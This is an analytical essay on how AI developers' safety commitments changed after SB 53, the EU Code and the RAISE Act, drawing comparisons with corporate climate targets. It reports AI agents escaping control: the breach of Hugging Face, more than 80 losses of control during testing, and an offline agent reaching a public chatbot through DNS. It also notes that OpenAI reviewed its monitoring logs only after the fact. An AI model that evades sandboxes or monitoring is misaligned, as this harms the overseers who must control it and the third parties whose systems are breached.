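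The burden of keeping the promises seems to have driven these changes more than the fear that someone would catch Anthropic breaking them. Outsiders could probably have noticed a long pause, but they could hardly have judged whether Anthropic's computers would withstand a foreign intelligence service. Both promises were very hard to keep, and Anthropic gave up both on the same day. Few outsiders could have checked its security against the insiders it excluded in May 2025, either.

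Anthropic also made some new promises that are easy to check. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed. Its precise deadlines used to govern when it had to test its models or stop training them, but they now mostly govern what it has to publish. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would not have added these promises, although publishing a report late is also much less disruptive than halting a training run.

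The timing is more striking. Four of Anthropic's revisions came shortly before or after a sign that the clause was about to matter.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance | ASL-3 came into force about seven weeks later |
| 14 May 2025 | Excluded staff with access to the weights | ASL-3 came into force eight days later |
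| 24 February 2026 | Removed the entry-level researcher threshold | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out |
| 8 July 2026 | Reworded the remaining research threshold | METR thinks models from a week later may have crossed the early-warning threshold |

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each of these changes and did not mention in any of them that an obligation was about to take effect. The reasons may still be sincere, because a company studies a rule most closely when it is about to apply it, and that is when it discovers that the rule is badly written. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic was fixing badly written rules or was reluctant to meet them. But corrections should sometimes tighten a clause, and all four changes made Anthropic's obligations lighter or, in the last case, probably harder to trigger.

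OpenAI's record is less uniform. It removed persuasion from its framework when its models were one step from the level that would have blocked them, which fits the pattern. But it kept biological weapons in the framework when its models were just as close, and then applied the safeguards. Filters can block many dangerous questions about biology without ruining a product, whereas persuasiveness is hard to separate from writing well. The different treatment of the two risks fits the prediction that organisations keep the promises they can fulfil with tolerable effort.

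Outside verification can explain little of these revisions, because there was little of it. Anthropic's policy provided for a yearly third-party review of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether its safeguards were good enough. The measurements that mattered were the developers' own tests of their models, which showed that a company would soon have to start meeting a commitment, not that it had broken one.

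Competition could also explain these changes. Anthropic's broader clause on competitors dates from October 2024, Google DeepMind's warning from February 2025 and OpenAI's clause from April 2025. Three developers that watch one another closely therefore adopted similar exceptions within about six months. They may have been copying each other's wording or reacting to the same market, and either would explain the sequence even if no outsider had been checking their commitments.

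## What changed when AI safety frameworks became legally enforceable

Until 2026, an AI developer that broke its own safety framework risked criticism but no specific penalty. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets the state fine large developers that break the frameworks they publish. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so each one decides which of its promises the state can enforce.

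### What California requires

The main duties in AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each company must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies as a result, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used internally.

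The law itself sets no thresholds or safeguards. A company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or a company's compliance with its framework. It makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements. If a company promises to test its models every three months, loses track of the date, and announces that it is on schedule, the exception might cover the announcement but not the late test.

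Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Even the maximum fine is small for the companies involved. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher for the watchdog group the Midas Project, says Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the earlier model of a firm choosing a target, such a small penalty would hardly affect what the firm promised. If the law did make developers more cautious, they were probably more worried about the publicity and the lawsuit than about the fine.

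The law gives outsiders more material to check. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under its framework. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, but the public cannot see these summaries. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a violation. But it does not require anyone independent to verify that a company followed its framework.

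### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that made it similar to California's law. Like that law, the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. As signed, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

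The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must write a safety and security framework, follow it and report to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that US companies have signed, though Meta declined. The duties on developers began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining them a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that is far more than California's $1 million.

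Companies were already doing much of what these laws require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of legislation up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law. The laws therefore changed the consequences of breaking a promise more than what companies had to promise.

### Anthropic's second document

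Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise to pause, as a voluntary policy. The promise was therefore already outside the enforceable document when Anthropic removed it about two months later.

Anthropic kept its promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote a new document that left some of them out. This was not quite relocation, because no regulator had ever enforced the original policy.

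The legal document is broader in one respect. Anthropic lists cyberattacks among the risks it covers, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its voluntary policy at the time treated cyberattacks as something to investigate and set no threshold for them. Both documents also cover models that Anthropic uses internally, since SB 53 requires a framework to do so and a model could sabotage research without being on sale.

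The two documents differ more on what happens when a model becomes dangerous. The voluntary policy of December 2025 still required Anthropic to withdraw a model or delete its weights if it could not safeguard the model adequately. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so it has reason to read the document harshly. But Anthropic's own description is consistent with this reading, since it mentions tiers and an "approach to mitigations" but no duty to stop.

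Gallagher concludes that Anthropic tried to minimise its commitments under the law. The company may instead have been reluctant to give legal force to a policy it already considered faulty. Karnofsky was already pushing for his rewrite when SB 53 became law, so Anthropic probably expected to change the policy soon. If the policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could still have changed it and would only have had to publish its reasons. Keeping the two separate mainly protected Anthropic from a fine if it broke the old policy before replacing it.

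### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its voluntary framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model exceeded the warning levels on all three of the company's tests of hacking ability. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

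The dispute was about what that rating required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to protect a model rated High in cybersecurity from theft and, before releasing it, from misuse. The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it or sabotaging their research.

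The Midas Project read the list literally and concluded that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards, because it had rated the model High and was using it internally. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, which it believed the model lacked. In the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

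The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's defence depends on the phrase "in conjunction with", which appears in the framework's description of the risk but not in its list of requirements. The entry for biological and chemical weapons at the same level has no misalignment requirement, so OpenAI apparently added one to the cybersecurity entry deliberately. A separate entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is rated High in any main risk area, and on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity requirement would largely repeat that rule. OpenAI's best argument is about the requirement's purpose, because the danger the framework describes is a model that is skilled at hacking and can also act alone for long periods.

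OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for it. Its spokesperson told Fortune that substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts supported the assumption about autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, even its own reading of the clause would have required the safeguards.

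Those safeguards were not ready. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but it reviewed their activity after the fact, so it could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI came close to admitting that it had not met the requirement.

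OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the clause was clear and that OpenAI should have admitted breaking it or changed it before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or ruling over the release appears to have become public since.

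A court would have to treat two possible violations differently. If OpenAI sincerely and reasonably believed its own reading of the clause, the good-faith exception would protect its statement that it had complied. The exception would not protect it from the charge of failing to follow the framework, which would depend on what the clause meant. Whether or not anyone intended it, the wording helped OpenAI by making a breach harder to prove, much as vagueness helped the firm in the earlier model.

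Google faced a similar complaint a week later. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1% for the model it was supposedly based on. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, then that additional ones had confirmed the update was safe. As with OpenAI, no independent body was responsible for settling the question before the release.

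### Which OpenAI document the law covered

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, it assumed that this document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named one before May 2026, but the Preparedness Framework is the most likely candidate. The law had required a published framework since January, and this document fitted the statute's definition. OpenAI responded to the accusation by arguing about the wording, and in the replies that Nolan reports, it did not say that the law applied to a different document.

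SB 53 can cover dangers that are too small for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the law covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as its SB 53 framework and as a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and would include practices that go beyond the law. If the Preparedness Framework had been the enforceable document since January, this was full relocation, because OpenAI took several promises out of the document that California could enforce but kept publishing them elsewhere.

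### What OpenAI put in and left out

The table compares the 2025 Preparedness Framework with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | Those risks, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, wider loss of control and harmful manipulation |
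| Models used only internally | Significant agents that advance the frontier | "In some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Safeguards at the lower danger level in cybersecurity | Specified kinds, including misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | "Appropriate" ones that reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
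| A competitor's weaker safeguards | May justify lower requirements, under conditions | No such clause |

OpenAI copied its definition of the most dangerous hacking ability from its Preparedness Framework into the legal document almost word for word. In both documents, a model meets the definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must then halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. The legal document says a model may be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, but it does not say that OpenAI must stop if the risk is too high.

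OpenAI's legal document also covers internal use more narrowly than the law's wording does. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets round oversight. OpenAI's document covers internal use only in some cases, and only for that one risk. No court has decided whether this is enough. The gap soon mattered. In July, an unreleased system that OpenAI was testing was one of the models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

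The legal document is stronger in other ways. It applies to much smaller disasters, and it leaves out the clause that allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. It also sets out levels for a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring, which the Preparedness Framework had listed only as subjects for research. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, so they may change a good deal.

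The most surprising addition is harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and covert campaigns to influence public opinion. OpenAI had removed the closely related risk of persuasion from its voluntary framework 13 months earlier. European rules are the most likely reason it returned, because the EU Code names manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must address, while SB 53 does not mention it. Even so, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no levels, so it has not restored a threshold that could block a release. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

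The document is only a summary for European purposes, so OpenAI may have made more detailed commitments to EU regulators that the public can't read. The comparison is more reliable for California, where the document is the framework OpenAI has to follow.

### Legal drafting or retreat

Ordinary legal drafting explains much of what OpenAI did. Lawyers commonly advise companies to keep what the law requires separate from what they hope to do. The Preparedness Framework is partly a research document, with untested ideas that OpenAI expects to revise, and its definition of severe harm did not match California's. OpenAI also wanted one document to satisfy regulators in California and Europe. The European Commission's power to issue fines was due to begin in August, which could explain why OpenAI acted in May.

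These reasons help explain why OpenAI wrote a second, enforceable document, but they explain less well what it left out. OpenAI copied the threshold that triggers a halt in development but not the rule to halt, which is no harder to write in legal language. The document also omits the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards. Less than four months before OpenAI published it, the Midas Project had accused the company of breaking that requirement. OpenAI had said it would clarify the requirement in future versions of the Preparedness Framework.

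The simplest explanation is that OpenAI did not want the state to be able to penalise it for breaking these promises. A cautious lawyer would also advise avoiding that risk, so legal drafting and retreat are compatible explanations. Lawyers may simply be carrying out the retreat that the first view of measurement predicts.

It is much less clear that the law made the companies promise less overall. OpenAI did not delete its promise to halt, and Anthropic had started rethinking its promise to pause before SB 53 passed. OpenAI's promise also seems to have kept some influence after it became voluntary. In July, several safety experts told Fortune that the models behind the Hugging Face attack appeared to have reached the highest danger level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this.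 Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, acknowledged that the definition of that level was vague enough to dispute, because it requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels". Returning to the February argument, he said that the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its absence to explain missing safeguards.

The following month OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical threshold, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the new safeguards caused costly delays to research. The partial pause fell short of the full halt that the framework describes, but it was more than SB 53 appeared to require.

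OpenAI also asked California that August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security throughout development. Like Amodei's call for legislation, this request is hard to explain if companies only want to avoid legal duties. But Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, pointed out that the rules would also burden smaller competitors less able to afford them.

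### When voluntary statements reach court

A promise outside the official framework can also create legal risk. SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, it could break the law, even though breaking the policy is not itself illegal.

Some older California laws apply whether or not a company described a policy as voluntary. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two of them over the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is the state's public nuisance law. An unfair-competition claim can also rest on the breach of another law, which could include SB 53.

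The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It also says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

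OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In KSL's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company has since made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing technical reports and strengthening its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

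The possible penalties are hard to compare with those under SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so the penalties for 400 violations by one defendant would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for every person a company misled, which could make the total very large for a company with millions of users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations.

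The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not mean that the agency has found wrongdoing by either company.

Cases like these make it riskier for companies to describe their current practices than to make promises about the future. If a company says that it tests its models in sealed environments, investigators can compare the claim with what it was doing at the time. A promise to halt development at some future threshold is harder to call deceptive unless the company never meant to keep it. Companies may therefore publish less about their current safety practices, as the Canadian oil producers did when they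 removed their environmental reports. But silence would protect OpenAI from only part of California's case, because the nuisance claim is about the danger its testing created, and OpenAI could face it even if it had never promised anything.

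## Whether weaker wording means weaker conduct

People who object to a weakened promise usually assume the organisation will now behave worse. Researchers can test this for climate targets by comparing the targets with the emissions companies report. There is much less evidence on AI developers, but Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their most valuable work in 2026, so we can compare what they did with what their policies required.

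### What became of the climate targets for 2020

Finnair, Finland's national airline, had an emissions target for 2020, but its financial statements that year did not mention it, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

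Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The companies had reported these targets to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. The average target was a cut of about 24%. The researchers counted a target as having disappeared if the company had not yet met it and stopped reporting on it without giving a final result.

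| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed it | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Target disappeared | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

Among companies that reported a final result, 88% had met their target, but the success rate for the whole group was probably lower. Jiang and colleagues calculated from companies' own figures that 63% of the vanished targets for total emissions would have been missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets vanished, about 72% of the whole group would have met their targets. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020.

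Companies that missed their targets did no worse than those that met them in share price, tone of press coverage, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Yet when companies first announced these targets, their press coverage and environmental ratings had improved. Only a third of the companies that missed their targets acknowledged it in the sustainability reports that the researchers could find.

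The press reported misses by only three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted them. In the days around the articles, FedEx's shares fell by 4.2% and Kraft Heinz's by 5.8%, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Other news could have caused both falls. If the articles caused them, admitting a failure can lower a company's share price, and companies that stay silent avoid this.

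These results count against the belief that commitments are more likely to last when nobody checks them. Nearly a third of the targets disappeared even though hardly anyone was asking about them, which we would not expect if checking were the main reason companies abandon promises. Companies whose emissions received more press attention were less likely to let a target disappear and more likely to meet it. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if scrutiny makes companies keep their commitments.

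One result points the other way, which is that targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries that required them to disclose environmental information, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it, as the first view predicts. They also suggest that successes reported in countries without such rules may be less reliable. Another possibility is that these laws exposed companies' emissions without leading anyone to ask about their targets. A company would then have more reason to abandon a failing target and could still do so unnoticed.

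The companies also set moderate targets and mostly met them, which is better than the earlier model predicts for a firm that faces no penalty. Either many had reasons to cut emissions unrelated to being caught, or the targets required little more than they would have done anyway.

### What a reporting rule did to emissions

In 2013 the United Kingdom began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The rule did not require them to set targets, so it shows how measurement can affect conduct without a promise.

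Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these companies with a control group of other European firms and found that the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to that group. If a British mill and a French mill each emitted 1,000,000 tonnes before the rule, and the French mill's emissions then fell to 950,000, an 8% effect would mean that the British mill's fell to about 874,000. The researchers found no significant change in the British companies' gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production.

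Other estimates also show that emissions fell, but by different amounts. Downar and colleagues (2020) put the effect at 14 to 18% in an earlier draft of the same paper. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same law. Estimates that vary by a factor of two depend heavily on the choice of companies and methods, so 8% is best read as a rough figure.

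The rule also left out suppliers' emissions, a gap that *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* investigates. A company could therefore lower its published total by outsourcing its most polluting work. If many did so, the real fall in emissions was smaller than the measured one.

The British results and the study of the 2020 targets together suggest that measurement could improve what companies do while weakening what they promise. A company that has to publish its emissions has a reason to reduce them, and also to drop any target the figures would show it missing. A researcher could test whether both happen by tracking the same British companies' targets and emissions, starting before 2013.

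### Whether quiet companies keep going

On average, companies whose 2020 targets disappeared cut their emissions by about as much as companies that met theirs. This is the best available evidence that companies often keep working towards a goal after they stop talking about it, because it rests on emissions figures, unlike the consultancy surveys described earlier or the Pathways Alliance's assurance that its intentions had not changed.

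But the average probably combines two kinds of company. Jiang and colleagues think that some companies silently removed targets they were likely to miss, while others replaced theirs with more ambitious targets for later years. The companies that set tougher targets were still making commitments, and their progress could make the whole group look better than the companies that gave up. The group was also more likely than the successful companies to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years.

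The companies report their own emissions figures, and the study leaves out those that disclose least, the ones that stopped reporting to CDP altogether. A target's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that a company has stopped cutting emissions, and better evidence that it was going to miss the target.

### Three pauses at AI developers

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, but GovAI found that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. OpenAI's voluntary framework still contained a rule for halting development. Within the year, both companies had stopped some of their work.

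OpenAI stopped first, pausing some training for two weeks from late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that the company's Astra model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity.

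OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards for a model at that level even during development. But on 7 August the company said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached that level (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI therefore began to pause before the rule clearly applied, and the attack may have influenced the decision more than the rule did.

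The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had said it would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system for others. By then Astra had its critical rating, so the general requirement for safeguards probably applied, but OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the escape.

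Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei says it did so to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The policy in force required a delay only in the two situations involving competitors described earlier, and he cited neither. He said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

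| | OpenAI, two weeks from late July | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, at least six weeks from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a published rule require it? | Not clearly, because OpenAI had not yet rated Astra critical | A general rule probably applied, but it did not specify a pause | Apparently not |
| Could outsiders have predicted it? | They could expect some response to a critical model, but not its length or scope | Only by assuming that OpenAI would react as it had in July | Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, but gave no sign of the date or length |
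| What did it cost? | Two weeks of some training, with the largest run held for longer | Eleven days of work on the most capable models | A delay of at least six weeks to its next model |

The financial cost is harder to judge. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running during the second pause, and OpenAI said it would not restart the training run in which the agent escaped, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September the company held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

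Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. Many things affect share prices, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, it gave up little by delaying. This is the problem of stringency again, for an action instead of a promise. Only someone with access to Anthropic's earlier plans could settle it. Another commenter replied that a fake delay would be so egregious that an employee would probably expose it.

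### What the pauses leave open

The delay shows that Anthropic was still willing to hold back a model after it dropped the promise to do so, but dropping the promise may still have made a difference. In November Anthropic also declared that it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which under its 2025 policy would probably have meant a much longer pause. Its conduct was therefore stricter than its new policy required, but probably more lenient than the old one required. However, Anthropic might have used the old policy's escape clause, in which case keeping the promise would not have led to a longer pause.

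With only two companies and such different incidents, nobody can separate the effect of OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules from the effect of the emergencies they faced. OpenAI kept a rule about halting and paused twice, but it was also dealing with an attack by its own agents and a second escape. Anthropic dropped its general promise and delayed once. It had found that its models had breached outside systems during tests, and 北京商报 reports that it responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training.

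All three pauses also happened within about five months, while politicians, regulators and the companies' own staff were calling for more caution. The companies might act differently when that pressure fades. And outsiders know about these pauses because the companies announced them, but have no comparable list of the times when managers considered pausing and decided to continue.

### What a promise adds to good conduct

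Even if an organisation behaves equally well with or without a promise, other people may need to know in advance what it will do. Suppose a manufacturer could spend £10 million on a factory for electric boilers. It would earn £15 million if the paper company bought them and nothing if it did not, so the factory is worth building only if the chance of a sale is above two thirds. If the manufacturer puts the chance at 50%, it will not build. If a promise from the paper company raises that estimate to 80%, it will build, and the paper company can then buy the boilers. Without the promise, the company might have been just as willing to switch but unable to.

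AI developers and governments face a similar problem when they decide how far to rely on a competitor's restraint. They know that Anthropic delayed in November 2026, but not what it will do before the next model. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Both can be right, but it is hard for others to plan around a mixed record. The policy does not resolve this uncertainty. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it still makes unconditionally.

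Anthropic did announce one practice that others can plan on. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is short and may not last, since Anthropic calls it an experiment, but it applies to future models and its length is specified.

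A written promise also helps staff who disagree with their managers. An engineer who thinks a model's security is too weak can point to a clause and say the company is about to break it. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy, but an employee who thought January was too soon to resume training would have no published standard to cite. Ortutay reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by then, which leaves the judgement to its leaders. The announcement did create a small promise, though, because if Anthropic had secretly started pretraining in December, staff could have shown that its public statement was false.

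Finally, a promise makes some failures visible. If Anthropic had started pretraining in November as planned, outsiders would have had nothing to object to, because it had never told them it would wait. Under the old policy, releasing a dangerous model without the required safeguards would have been a breach, and GovAI thinks this would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and perhaps action by regulators. People can still overlook these failures, though, as they did with most of the missed 2020 climate targets.

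A company can also adopt a practice before promising to follow it. On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to "codify these practices". A promise made this way may require little more than the company already does, but it would still give staff and outsiders something to hold the company to once the emergency has passed.

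## Which designs keep commitments demanding

Nobody has run a clean trial of ways to keep commitments demanding. The case for each design rests partly on reasoning and partly on what happened when a regulator, rater or company tried something similar.

### Minimum content and a cost for silence

An outside body can set a minimum that a commitment must contain, so that organisations can promise more but not less. SBTi does this for climate targets. ESMA did it for fund names, and many fund managers responded by adding fossil-fuel exclusions.

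A minimum requirement constrains only what it specifies. SB 53 requires developers to have capability thresholds but doesn't set any itself. OpenAI's legal framework covers harmful manipulation, as the EU Code requires, but doesn't set a level that would block a release. A list of required subjects stops a developer from leaving one out, but the developer can still write something undemanding about each.

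If the minimum is too high, organisations may leave the scheme. In the earlier model, a firm that is certain to be caught gains x by announcing a target of x, misses it with probability (x/10)² and loses 10 if it misses. Its best target is 5, which gives a payoff of 2.5. A required minimum of 7 lowers the payoff to 2.1, and a minimum of 8 lowers it to 1.6. If the firm could get 2 by staying outside the scheme and publishing something vague, it would accept a minimum of 7 and reject a minimum of 8.

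Penalising silence makes staying outside less attractive. If the penalty removes 1 of those 2, the firm also accepts the minimum of 8. The best evidence comes from American hospitals, nearly all of which began reporting once silence cost them part of their Medicare payment increase. Canada's greenwashing law, by contrast, made claims riskier but did not penalise silence, and the oil sands companies deleted their claims.

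Leapfrog's defeat in court shows the danger of penalising organisations that don't report by guessing at their conduct. It is safer to record only that the information is missing. A registry of climate targets could mark each expired target as met, missed or not reported. Readers would then have seen the names of the 320 companies whose 2020 targets disappeared, without anyone having to guess their emissions. The registry would do nothing about companies that replace a hard target with an easy one.

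### Version histories and advance notice

An organisation can publish every version of a commitment, with each change marked and a reason given for it. This makes dropped or narrowed clauses much easier to notice. Otherwise outsiders have to compare the texts themselves, as Steven Adler did with OpenAI's framework.

Anthropic keeps the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy on one page and explains each revision. In May 2026 the page had marked-up comparisons for four revisions, but not for the rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026, which changed the policy most. For a complete rewrite, a table of old and new clauses would probably help readers more, because a marked-up version would be mostly crossed-out text.

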